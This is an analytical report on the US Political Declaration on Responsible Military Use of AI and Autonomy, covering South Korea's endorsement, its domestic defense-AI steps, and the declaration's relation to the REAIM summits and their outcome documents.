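# South Korea and the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

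## What does the declaration ask of the states that endorse it?

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page statement about how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). It contains ten recommended measures and six commitments. The United States wrote it and invited other governments to endorse it. Endorsement creates no legal obligation. South Korea endorsed the declaration in November 2023. By the end of 2024, 58 states had done so, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

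Most of the declaration's ideas came from the Pentagon. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI (responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability), and NATO later adopted a very similar set. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, treats the declaration as an international version of those texts. Bonnie Jenkins, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, announced it on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first REAIM summit on military AI. Reuters (2023) reported that she invited all states to join.

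No other state publicly endorsed the declaration at first. American officials then negotiated a revised text with other governments, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsing states in London on 1 November 2023. Later that month, the U.S. State Department (2023) listed 45 endorsing states besides the United States, including the Republic of Korea, in a statement with the same title as the declaration.

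### From twelve practices to ten measures

The February list, which Inside Unmanned Systems printed in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, had twelve practices, and the November version has ten measures. Ten of the twelve practices have a direct successor in the November text, and none were merged, although Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the change as a consolidation (Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*). The negotiators dropped the practice on human control of nuclear weapons decisions. They moved the one on continuing discussions into the commitments at the end and cut its sentence about applying the practices to exports of military AI.

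The ten survivors changed too, some of them more than the headline count suggests.

| Measure | What states should do (November 2023) | Change from February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Make sure their armed forces adopt the principles and put them into practice | February had "adopt, publish, and implement"; "publish" is gone |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep military AI within international law; consider how AI could help protect civilians | "Effective steps" became "appropriate steps"; the part on civilians is new |
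| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications | February covered "all" such AI; "effectively and appropriately" is new |
| D | Take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias | "Deliberate" became "proactive" |
| E | See that the relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | A phrase on "appropriate levels of human judgment" is gone |
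| F | Develop AI with methods, data sources and documentation that their own defense staff can understand and audit | February required auditability only, and named no auditor |
| G | Train the people who use AI, or approve its use, to know what it can and cannot do | The mention of automation bias is new |
| H | Give each AI capability an explicit, well-defined use and engineer it for that use | None |
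| I | Test safety, security and effectiveness over the whole life cycle; monitor systems that go on learning | Almost none |
| J | Put safeguards in place against failure | In February, detecting unintended consequences and shutting a system down were requirements; now they are examples |

Michael Depp, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compared the versions for the website Lawfare. Apart from the loss of the nuclear clause, he judged every change an improvement or very minor (Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*). That seems generous. The additions on transparency and automation bias gave states more to do, but a government that signed in November no longer had to publish its principles under measure A, and it could meet measure J without building a shutdown function into every system. Edits like these make a text easier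 to sign, and the revision was meant to widen support.

### The terms that decide how much a measure demands

The declaration covers "military AI capabilities", which include weapons, software that helps commanders decide, systems that combine intelligence data, and also programs for payroll, recruiting and promotion. The best guide to the declaration's wording is *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a line-by-line commentary by two Pentagon advisers, Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks (2023). Steene helped develop the declaration, while Jenks, an Army law-of-war adviser, did not.

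The declaration's definitions are also broad. Artificial intelligence means the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns or making predictions. Autonomy is a spectrum and involves a system operating without further human intervention after someone activates it. Both are working definitions, and the drafters acknowledged that states interpret the concepts differently.

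"Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the ten measures. Steene and Jenks explain it as a sliding scale, on which worse consequences of failure call for more rigorous testing (measure I) and stricter safeguards (measure J). This is sensible because the declaration covers both payroll software and missile defense, and no single standard could fit both. It also leaves each state to decide where a system falls on the scale. Measure B is similarly flexible. A legal review is one appropriate step, and Steene and Jenks also list training in the law of armed conflict or a procedure for reporting violations.

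Measure C applies to "high-consequence applications", a term the text does not define beyond making clear that it can include weapon systems. Steene and Jenks illustrate the measure with a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. The directive requires senior officials to review such weapons, with some exceptions, before formal development and again before fielding. An endorsing state could copy that procedure or design a lighter one. The measure covers development and deployment but not use, which the drafters dealt with under legal compliance, care and training.

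Under measure D, states should minimize "unintended bias", meaning bias that nobody chose, for instance by race, religion or sex. An army could still have its promotion software favor candidates who speak a needed language, because that preference is deliberate. Steene and Jenks also defend the word "minimize", arguing that no one can eliminate unintended bias completely.

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. The remedy in Measure G is training, because operators and commanders who know where a system fails are better placed to overrule it.

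Measure F uses "transparent" and "auditable" in a narrow sense. The state's own defense personnel must be able to audit the system, but Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the measure gives outsiders no such role.

### The six commitments

The measures are phrased with "should". After them comes a shorter list phrased with "will", in which endorsing states undertake to:

- implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI;
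- make their commitment to the declaration public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing it;
- support other appropriate efforts to keep military use of AI responsible and lawful;
- continue discussions with one another about how they develop and use such systems;
- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones;
- engage the rest of the international community, including in other forums.

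The November text contains promises to keep talking and to promote the practices, although Depp wrote that the revision had dropped both. The endorsing states later met and set up working groups in March 2024.

The promise of publicity matters most to people outside government because it is the only one that leaves a public record. It has two parts. A state can make its commitment public by letting its name appear on a list or by announcing its decision to endorse. Releasing information on implementation would take continuing work, and the drafters set no deadline, format or minimum content for it. A ministry could publish its testing rules in full or a single paragraph in a policy paper, and either could count as appropriate.

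### A worked example

If an army bought software that watches camera images of a fortified border and alerts a soldier whenever it detects movement, the measures would apply. The software would be a military AI capability even though it fires nothing and identifies no one.

Legal review (measure B) would have to cover what happens after an alert. If a patrol goes out to look, the legal risk is modest. If the alert informs a decision to open fire, the reviewers need to know whether soldiers will still have the time and information to tell a farmer from an infiltrator, as the law of armed conflict requires. They should also consider whether the same cameras could help protect civilians, for example by spotting someone who has strayed toward a minefield.

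The army then has to write down what the software is for (measure H). "Border security" would be too vague. Engineers can build for a specific use, such as "detect people and vehicles moving within two kilometers of these fixed cameras, by day and night, and alert an operator." A specific description also makes clear when the legal review and the tests no longer apply, for example if someone later proposes connecting the software to a remotely operated gun.

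Testing (measure I) depends on that definition, as Steene and Jenks also say. The testers would run the software on images from every season, in fog, snow and darkness, with deer as well as people, and count missed intruders and false alarms. They would repeat the tests after each update. If the software keeps learning from operators' corrections, the army must also monitor it, since a system that learns to ignore deer might also learn to ignore a person crawling.

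Training (measure G) has to address both too little and too much trust in the software. If 990 of every 1,000 alerts are animals, operators will soon start dismissing alerts out of habit and may dismiss the ten that matter. Soldiers who have come to rely on the software may also assume that no alerts means the border is empty, when fog could be blocking the cameras. This second error is a form of automation bias, and operators can guard against it only if they have seen the test results.

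Shutdown (measure J) requires someone on duty with the authority and means to switch off the software when it malfunctions, for example when alerts suddenly triple for no visible reason. The post also needs a way to carry on without it, which probably means having enough soldiers who still know how to watch the cameras themselves.

An army that did all this would have a better system than one that simply installed the software. But the declaration does not set the share of intruders the software may miss. Two endorsing states could run the same product, one accepting a miss rate of 1 percent and the other 20 percent, and both could describe their testing as appropriate and rigorous. Neither would have to disclose its figure to the other or to its own public.

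### Criticism and reply

Criticism of the declaration centers on that latitude. The Arms Control Association called it a positive signal but an inadequate response in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), published the day Jenkins announced the declaration. Michael Klare, a senior fellow there, pointed out that principles are not formal rules, so a state can endorse them, claim to follow them and "then violate them with impunity". The text supports his point, since it provides for no inspections, no complaints procedure and no reporting to an outside body. Steene and Jenks agree that the declaration neither changes existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. The law of armed conflict binds a state's use of AI whether or not the state endorses the declaration.

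Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, went further. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), it objected that the document prohibits nothing, not even weapons that no human can meaningfully control, and called its vision of responsible use vague. The group also noted that the declaration was weaker than a joint proposal the United States had already put forward in UN talks, with South Korea among the co-sponsors, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons. Both organizations were writing about the February version, but their objections also apply to the November text, because the revision added no prohibitions or means of enforcement.

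The military lawyer Charles Dunlap criticized the declaration from the other side, arguing that the United States should not accept limits that international law does not require and that "could hobble the ability of commanders" to exploit AI. An article in Lawfare responded that stating norms early helps because safeguards against problems such as unintended bias have to be in place from the start of development. The article, also published by CNAS (2023), defended the declaration's broad wording as a strength because many countries could easily agree to it.

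The drafters defend the declaration as the start of a process. Steene and Jenks call it "still only a first step", to be followed by meetings at which states exchange practices and lessons. Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, said it gives states a basis for common understanding and a community in which to share what works (Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). Kahn describes it in terms of confidence-building measures, the information-sharing arrangements that helped Cold War rivals avoid accidental war. Such measures were meant to work together, and she says they become norms as they accumulate. She adds that the declaration covers all military AI, while the long UN debate on lethal autonomous weapons covers only a fraction of it.

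She is right about scope, because a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover the border software above or a program that ranks targets for a human commander. But this does not answer Stop Killer Robots, whose complaint is about the weapons a ban would cover. For those weapons, the declaration permits whatever existing law permits.

The claim about building state practice is harder to judge because it is a prediction that comes true only if armies change what they do. Depp, who supports the declaration, warned that talking only to governments that already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm". Kahn wrote in January 2024 that states still needed a way to measure progress on the principles. By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, described the declaration's capacity-building work as "previously done". Without an agreed measure,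 outsiders have to judge whether endorsement has changed anything in a country mostly from what its government chooses to publish.

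## What has South Korea done as an endorsing state?

South Korea endorsed the declaration between 1 and 13 November 2023. It was not among the 31 states on the list that the White House published on 1 November, the day Harris spoke in London. That list included Japan and Singapore but not the Netherlands, which had co-hosted the first REAIM summit with South Korea in February 2023. Both hosts were among the 45 states that the U.S. State Department listed later in November. The Asia Business Daily, in *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*, dated the second list to 13 November, as did a Pentagon news item on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit.

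No Korean government statement giving the exact day South Korea joined or its reason for joining seems to be public. The Asia Business Daily relied on the State Department for its story and cited no Korean ministry. The absence of both REAIM hosts, South Korea and the Netherlands, from the first list may not be significant. Twelve other governments, including those of Austria, Greece and Türkiye, joined in the same twelve days, and neither Seoul nor The Hague is known to have explained its absence.

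Japan was more forthcoming than South Korea. At an event that Bonnie Jenkins convened on 13 November, Japan's ambassador to the UN announced that his country "fully endorses this Declaration". In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador ISHIKANE Kimihiro*, Ishikane (2023) also gave reasons, including that the text affirms states' accountability for the AI they deploy, and asked governments to disclose more about their AI strategies and military applications. South Korea has also made its commitment public, as the Declaration requires, but as far as outsiders can tell, it did so only by allowing the United States to list it as an endorsing state.

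On 4 and 5 December, the South Korean government held a conference on military AI with the UN. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed sessions on AI in military decision-making, AI in weapon systems, legal and ethical issues, and discussions under way in other international forums.

### The meeting in Maryland

The State Department had promised to hold the first meeting of endorsing states in the first quarter of 2024. In January, Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said only that it would happen in the first half of the year. Officials did not answer when DefenseScoop asked why the date had apparently moved (*US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration*). The meeting still took place in the first quarter, on 19 and 20 March at the University of Maryland, with 161 representatives of 60 countries, some of them online.

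Breaking Defense, in *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, counted 46 endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 observers at the meeting. By then 54 states had endorsed the declaration, one of them during the meeting, so about eight endorsers did not attend.

The University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* lists South Korea, with Ukraine and the Netherlands, among numerous states that briefed the others at the meeting on how they were developing policies and practices to implement the declaration. No text of the Korean briefing seems to be public, which fits the meeting's closed-door format. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state who opened the meeting, told Breaking Defense that its value lay in governments discussing their difficulties directly with each other in private. The briefing is good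 evidence that South Korea kept its promise to continue discussing military AI with other endorsing states, but weak evidence of what its armed forces do.

The rest of the agenda drew heavily on American experience. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office presented its Responsible AI Toolkit, online guidance for officials that it had published in November 2023. Participants repeatedly discussed unintended bias, which can cause military software to mistake a civilian for a combatant.

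### The working groups

The endorsing states also set up three working groups to go through the measures in more detail. Breaking Defense described how they divided the work:

| Group | Chairs | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H (well-defined uses), I (testing), J (safeguards against failure) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E (appropriate care), F (auditable methods and documentation), G (training) |
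| Oversight | Austria | B (legal compliance), C (review by senior officials), D (unintended bias) |

No group seems to have taken on Measure A, which covers adopting principles. The Americans took on the most technical measures because, as the Pentagon's Madeline Mortelmans put it, they had a "comparative advantage" in them.

South Korea chaired none of the three groups, and it is unknown whether it joined any. The chairs invited every interested endorsing state to take part, and observers could join too. But the public accounts, including the summary of the State Department's announcement in Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), name only the five chairs.

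One public paper, *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024), gives an idea of the work. West wrote it to support Canada's chairing of the accountability group, with some funding from the Canadian defense department. Much of the paper discusses what "appropriate care" in measure E might mean, since the phrase is not a standard in the law of armed conflict or in international criminal law. To West, it means that commanders and operators should make conscious decisions for each situation, based on their training, their knowledge of the system, the target and the surroundings, and the law's requirements. She argues that existing law on the responsibility of commanders and states can already deal with violations involving AI, so armies need systems that behave predictably and people with the training and discipline to use them. These are her own views,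 which the group may not have shared, and her recommendations are for Canada.

The groups were to work for a year and prepare for a second full meeting in 2025. There is no public sign that this meeting took place. Palayer, Bruun and Vincent Boulanin reviewed 2025 for the next edition of the SIPRI yearbook. Their review is detailed enough to give the number of days on which UN experts discussed autonomous weapons and to note that Spain's REAIM summit was delayed to 2026, but it records no meeting of the declaration's endorsers. It mentions the declaration only as one of several initiatives in a report by the UN Secretary-General.

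There is also no public trace of a working group meeting since January 2025, when the administration that launched the process left office. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn suggested that REAIM take over some of the declaration's capacity-building work, which they described in the past tense. Horowitz helped plan the first meeting while at the Pentagon, so his use of the past tense is some evidence that the work has stopped. The process has most likely lapsed, though private meetings are possible and no one seems to have formally ended it.

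If so, South Korea has had no regular forum since early 2025 for exchanging information or refining the measures with other endorsing states. It could still carry out the measures at home and report publicly on how it does so.

### What South Korea has published about its own practice

The fullest official account in English of what South Korea has done is a seven-page paper it sent to the UN in 2025, when the Secretary-General asked states for their views on military AI outside the field of lethal autonomous weapons. Most of the declaration's ten measures have some counterpart in the paper, although it is not organized around the declaration.

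| Measure | Closest passage in South Korea's 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| A: adopt principles | Six principles, beginning with AI that is "ethical and human-centric" |
| B: legal compliance | AI must comply with international law, including human rights law; nothing on legal reviews |
| C: senior oversight | Support for "robust national oversight mechanisms"; a high-level committee in the defense ministry |
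| D: unintended bias | Safeguards against bias from data, algorithms and other sources |
| E: appropriate care | Humans remain responsible; "appropriate human involvement" in development, deployment and use |
| F: auditable methods | Personnel should be able to explain and trace outputs; nothing on documentation or audits |
| G: training | Support for training programs; automation bias appears as a risk |
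| H: well-defined uses | None |
| I: testing | Support for rigorous testing, formal validation and continuous monitoring |
| J: safeguards | Safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences; nothing on shutting a system down |

South Korea went further than the declaration on two points. It called for measures on human judgment and control over the use of force, although the negotiators had cut a phrase about human judgment from measure E in 2023. It also wanted humans to keep control of decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, which was the subject of the practice the negotiators dropped.

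The paper gives less detail on what South Korea already does. The government wrote that it "supports discussions and dialogues" on developing measures for testing, oversight, monitoring and training, but did not say that its own forces had them in place. The domestic steps it reported were new bodies in the Ministry of National Defense: a Data Policy Division in 2022, a Defense Data and AI Committee in 2024 and a Defense AI Policy team in 2025. The committee is the ministry's highest decision-making body on the subject, so it is the closest equivalent to the senior oversight in measure C. But South Korea did not say whether the committee reviews individual systems before the armed forces deploy them, as senior Pentagon officials do for many autonomous weapons.

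It is also hard to credit the declaration with any of this. The Data Policy Division is older than the declaration, and South Korea did not present the committee or the policy team as a response to it. The paper names the declaration once, in a list of initiatives outside the UN that should complement the UN's work, and does not mention that South Korea had endorsed it.

The defense ministry's publicity is mostly about adopting AI quickly. On 18 November 2025 the defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, chaired a review meeting of about 30 officials, including the vice chiefs of staff of the armed services. According to the Ministry of National Defense (2025) in *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation*, they discussed private companies' access to military data, teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, and "AI combat staff" (software to assist commanders). Ahn called AI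 essential because the number of troops is falling. The ministry's account doesn't mention ethics, legal review or the declaration. Officials may still have discussed these subjects, but the account suggests what the ministry wanted the public to know about the meeting.

The defense ministry reorganized in January 2026. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, a brief published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, describes a new deputy minister who oversees the adoption of AI across the ministry and a new Defense Artificial Intelligence Planning Bureau in charge of AI policy and data strategy. Until then, the ministry, the procurement agency, the armed services and various research institutes had shared the responsibility, with no one in overall charge. A single responsible official could make the declaration's measures much easier to carry out, because that person could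 insist on a test or a legal review, but Choi describes the job as speeding up decisions and getting AI into use.

South Korea already has many military uses and plans for AI to which the measures could apply. Front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division use AI to analyze surveillance footage near the border with North Korea, much like the imaginary army in the worked example above. The ministry and the procurement agency have quadrupled the 2026 budget for AI in command and control, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving, to 142.7 billion won. The Kill Chain, South Korea's plan for striking North Korean missiles before launch, would also use AI to help identify and track targets and speed up the decision to strike. This is a clear example of a "high-consequence application" under measure C. Choi worries that faster decisions of this kind would leave less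 time to communicate with the other side in a crisis, and that errors by AI systems could lead to unintended escalation.

These accounts don't explain how a Korean AI system gets from development to approval, or link that process to the declaration. The army may well have tested its border software thoroughly and put it through a legal review. The ministry may also have rules on testing and legal review that it has published only in Korean or not at all. The declaration's promise of publicity is loose enough to allow that.

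### The missing law

South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, does not cover defense. On 27 January 2026, more than two years after the country endorsed the declaration, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted a bill to fill the gap, as MLex reported in *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). They wanted a national strategy for defense AI and a legal framework for its "safe and responsible use". They wrote that the country had no separate legal basis for systematically regulating how defense AI is developed, operated and kept safe. This does not mean that the armed forces have no rules, since a ministry can regulate a good deal by internal directive, as the Pentagon does.

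According to Choi, the plan was to pass the law by mid-2026. On 14 April the National Assembly's defense committee approved 19 bills. In *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation*, South Korea's Ministry of National Defense (2026) named several of them, including one on semiconductors for military use. The AI bill is not among those named, but the list is incomplete. It is unclear what has happened to the bill since then.

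That spring, two researchers at South Korea's AI safety institute were still recommending basic safeguards. In *AI 시대 미국 국방부 '최고 디지털 및 인공지능 사무소(CDAO)'의 등장과 역할 변화*, 장 and 최 (2026) studied the Pentagon office that had presented its toolkit in Maryland and drew lessons for South Korea. They called for a single body to direct defense AI strategy, for ethical controls on AI in weapons, and for attention to safety wherever the armed forces operate AI. The new bureau may satisfy the first recommendation. The other two overlap with what South Korea endorsed in 2023, which suggests that these two researchers thought the country still had work to do.

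### AI in the alliance with the United States

South Korea and the United States have many other opportunities to discuss military AI. Their defense ministers meet every year, and on 30 October 2024 they agreed to set up a committee, at the level just below their own, to guide joint work on defense technology. They named autonomy, AI and teams of crewed and uncrewed systems as priorities, according to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *56th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2024). The paragraph on technology does not mention the declaration, although both governments had endorsed it and South Korea had hosted the second REAIM summit seven weeks earlier. The omission may mean little, since the ministers were writing about what to build together. Still, the paragraph would have been an easy place to tie joint development to the declaration's measures.

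The cooperation has continued without the working groups. Choi notes that in a December 2025 work report, the Korean ministry planned to expand joint work on AI with the United States through regular and ad hoc meetings.

The two militaries will also share some of the results. Since 2015, they have commanded their combined operations in Korea through a joint system. South Korea is upgrading it with AI that analyzes the battlefield situation and supports commanders' decisions, and aims to have the new version working by 2029. Korean and American officers would then rely on the same software in a war, so both governments would have reason to care how it was tested and how its users were trained. 장 and 최 propose that South Korea and its allies jointly certify data and AI models so that their systems can work together. The declaration leaves each country to set its own testing standards, but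 joint certification could give the two countries a common one.

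## How does the declaration relate to the REAIM summits?

The declaration and REAIM are separate processes, although the first text of each appeared in The Hague on 16 February 2023. Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* traces REAIM to the Dutch parliament, which in 2021 told its government to lead in setting global norms for military AI. The government decided to hold a large summit, and South Korea joined as co-host. About 2,500 people attended, compared with about 200 at a typical UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons, and 80 governments were represented. The program included a wargame, an academic forum and product demonstrations.

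On the second day, 57 governments endorsed the summit's Call to Action. They promised to continue a global dialogue, invited states to write national strategies and called for an expert commission on military AI. According to Kahn, the Call mostly urges governments to acknowledge that military AI matters and needs safety and ethical standards, without adding substantial new measures.

The United States announced its own text, with twelve practices, the same day. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023) reports that this shocked some of those attending. It can't have surprised everyone, since the Americans had already worked on the text with a few other countries. In his closing speech that day, South Korea's foreign minister, Park Jin, urged other governments to support the Call to Action and said that Korea "appreciates the efforts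 of the United States" to develop a declaration (*Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin*, 2023). He also announced that South Korea would host the second summit. South Korea endorsed the US declaration nine months later.

### Open summits and closed meetings

| | The declaration | REAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | The United States | The Netherlands and South Korea in 2023, then a changing group of host governments |
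| Who may attend | Governments only: endorsing states and observers | Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners |
| What it produces | One text with ten measures, and working groups to help carry them out | A new outcome document at each summit, and a report by an expert commission |
| How many states joined | 58 by November 2024 | 57 in 2023, 61 in 2024, 45 in 2026 |

Mallory Stewart, who had opened the Maryland meeting, told Breaking Defense why the world needed both the declaration and REAIM. The UN brings together all countries on all issues, and conferences like REAIM include activists and other groups outside government. The declaration added a private forum open only to governments and limited to military uses of AI.

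Her South Korean counterparts emphasized broader participation. Opening the Seoul summit that September, Cho (2024) argued in *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* that governing military AI "cannot be the work of states alone" and called the mix of participants REAIM's unique strength. Her point and Cho's both seem right. An army is unlikely to describe a failed test in front of arms makers and campaigners, but companies build much of the software and know things about it that defense ministries don't.

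The contrast is also less sharp than Stewart suggested. REAIM has a ministerial session for governments, and the supporters counted for its documents are governments.

### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea faced some complaints left over from the summit in The Hague. Boulanin, who was there, reports that a small group of mainly Western states drafted the Call to Action and circulated it very late. The organizers also listed governments as endorsers unless they actively opted out, so the figure of 57 is weaker evidence of support than the later figures. India, Brazil and South Africa were among the countries not on the list. In December 2023, South Korea announced that it would hold regional consultations before its own summit to make the process more inclusive.

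The summit took place on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. It drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Sixty-two organizations contributed to 47 breakout sessions. Korean companies exhibited in the hotel lobby, and South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that they used the chance to promote their products. Campaigners had objected to this kind of display in The Hague, arguing that it legitimized military AI. The hosts addressed the complaint about drafting but not this one.

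Sixty-one states, including South Korea, the United States, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine, supported the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action. Cho presented it as "our collective answer to the Call to Action", which places it in REAIM's own series of documents. Boulanin had wondered beforehand whether South Korea would base a stronger outcome on the American declaration. Cho's closing speech did not mention the declaration.

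About 30 of the governments present did not sign, including India, Israel and China. China had supported the Call to Action in 2023, and it sent a delegation to the summit and took part in the ministerial session before declining. In *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada offered two explanations: China did not want to hamper its military competition with the United States, and it prefers UN-led frameworks to those it sees as dominated by the West. The first is plausible conjecture. The second has some support, because China's delegates at the summit pointed to their own Global Initiative for AI Governance, launched in October 2023. It may also matter that the Blueprint is longer and more specific than the Call, and that the Call's opt-out rule had made joining easy.

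### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026, with South Korea as a co-host. Spain had planned to hold it in the second half of 2025. According to *Summit 2026*, by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the aim was to turn principles that states had already agreed into practical measures.

The resulting document, Pathways to Action (REAIM (2026)), is more practical than its predecessors. It recommends domestic measures such as legal reviews, audit trails, and a training phase before soldiers use a new system in operations. It also recommends measures between states, including exchanges of information on how each conducts its legal reviews, joint exercises, and crisis communication to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. Other recommendations cover work with industry. The wording is often soft ("consider", "encourage"), and the document, like the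 earlier ones, is not binding.

Fewer states signed Pathways than earlier REAIM documents. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The count had reached 40 by late February, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45. It includes South Korea but not the United States or China, which makes Pathways the first REAIM document that neither of those two has signed.

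Some delegates attributed the hesitation to tension between the United States and its European allies, which made governments wary of signing any joint text. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), written for RSIS, a research school in Singapore, Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu add that the delay led to a loss of momentum and that the summit ended with no sign of a fourth summit.

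Harjani and Liu compared Pathways with the five core recommendations that REAIM's expert commission made in September 2025. They found that it included two and omitted three: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

### The texts side by side

The table compares the ten measures of the November 2023 declaration with the two later REAIM documents. The Blueprint's wording comes from The Readable's *Full statement* (2024).

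| Measure | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A: adopt principles | National strategies, principles and, as appropriate, laws | Policies and doctrine to put REAIM's principles into practice |
| B: legal compliance | Compliance with international law, including human rights law; encourages legal reviews | The same, with legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons |
| C: senior oversight | National oversight as a subject for discussion; nothing on senior officials | A national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer |
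| D: unintended bias | Safeguards against bias from data, algorithms and other sources | Bias as a problem for better testing methods to address |
| E: appropriate care | Appropriate human involvement, including human judgment and control over the use of force | Software that advises on decisions should support human judgment and never replace it |
| F: auditable methods | Personnel able to understand and trace outputs; nothing on audits | Audit trails and documentation over the whole life cycle |
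| G: training | A subject for discussion | Training on capabilities and limitations, with a familiarization phase |
| H: well-defined uses | None | Systems tied to the "defined use cases" for which they passed testing |
| I: testing | A subject for discussion | Testing in proportion to benefits and risks; certification where appropriate |
| J: safeguards | Safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences; nothing on shutdown | Risk assessments and incident reporting; nothing on shutdown |

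The Blueprint touches on nine of the Declaration's ten measures but is weaker on most of the practical ones. States that endorse the Declaration accept that they "should ensure" rigorous testing, while supporters of the Blueprint commit to "further discussions" on developing such measures. A country whose army has no testing program could meet the Blueprint's commitment by taking part in those discussions. The Blueprint uses the same wording for oversight, monitoring and training.

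The Blueprint goes further than the declaration in other respects. It covers arms races, escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and AI in cyber and information operations, none of which appear in the declaration's ten measures. It also includes the reference to human judgment that the American negotiators cut from measure E.

The Blueprint mentions the declaration once, in paragraph 19. The paragraph lists it with REAIM's own commission, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons and several other efforts, and stresses that all of them should be "synergistic and complementary". It gives the declaration no special standing. Pathways has a similar list of related developments, which includes the UN resolutions and the expert group but not the declaration.

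This is odd, because Pathways is much closer in substance to the declaration than the 2024 document is. It includes defined uses and audit trails, which the 2024 document lacked. The United States had stopped signing REAIM's documents by the time they resembled the declaration's list.

The six principles in the paper on military AI that South Korea sent to the UN in 2025 closely match the Blueprint's, as does the paper's wording on human involvement, traceability and oversight. South Korea evidently described its policy in the language of the summit it had hosted. Any overlap between the paper and the declaration's measures therefore probably came through the Seoul summit.

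### The clause on nuclear weapons

One American proposal was removed from the declaration and later appeared in a REAIM document. The declaration's February 2023 text called for humans to stay involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy and covers much more than the launch order. "Informing" would presumably extend the requirement to early-warning systems, so a human would have to check any warning of incoming missiles.

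The November 2023 text has no such clause. Depp says it was dropped because many signatories did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. He thought the United States should take the idea to the other permanent members of the Security Council, while Kahn suggested a separate commitment among nuclear powers.

The provision on human control of nuclear weapons reappeared in Seoul ten months later. Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint repeats the February wording almost exactly and adds the phrase "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The addition looks designed to meet the objection Depp describes, since a government could now support human control without seeming to accept nuclear weapons. No negotiator seems to have confirmed this publicly. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, supported the Blueprint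 with this phrase included.

China did not sign in Seoul, but it soon accepted a narrower version of the principle of human control. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", a statement the UN General Assembly later noted in resolution 80/23. The statement covers only the decision, not the actions that inform it. The principle itself can't have been the reason China didn't sign in Seoul, though the broader wording there might have contributed.

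Pathways does not mention nuclear weapons. Harjani and Liu find this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals, and they note that every such state voted against resolution 80/23 or abstained. But four nuclear-armed states had accepted the nuclear clause in Seoul, and three of them (Britain, France and Pakistan) also endorsed Pathways. Their reluctance would better explain why there is no binding agreement, which the expert commission had wanted, than why Pathways leaves out a non-binding sentence they had already supported. South Korea was still calling for human control of nuclear decisions in its 2025 paper.

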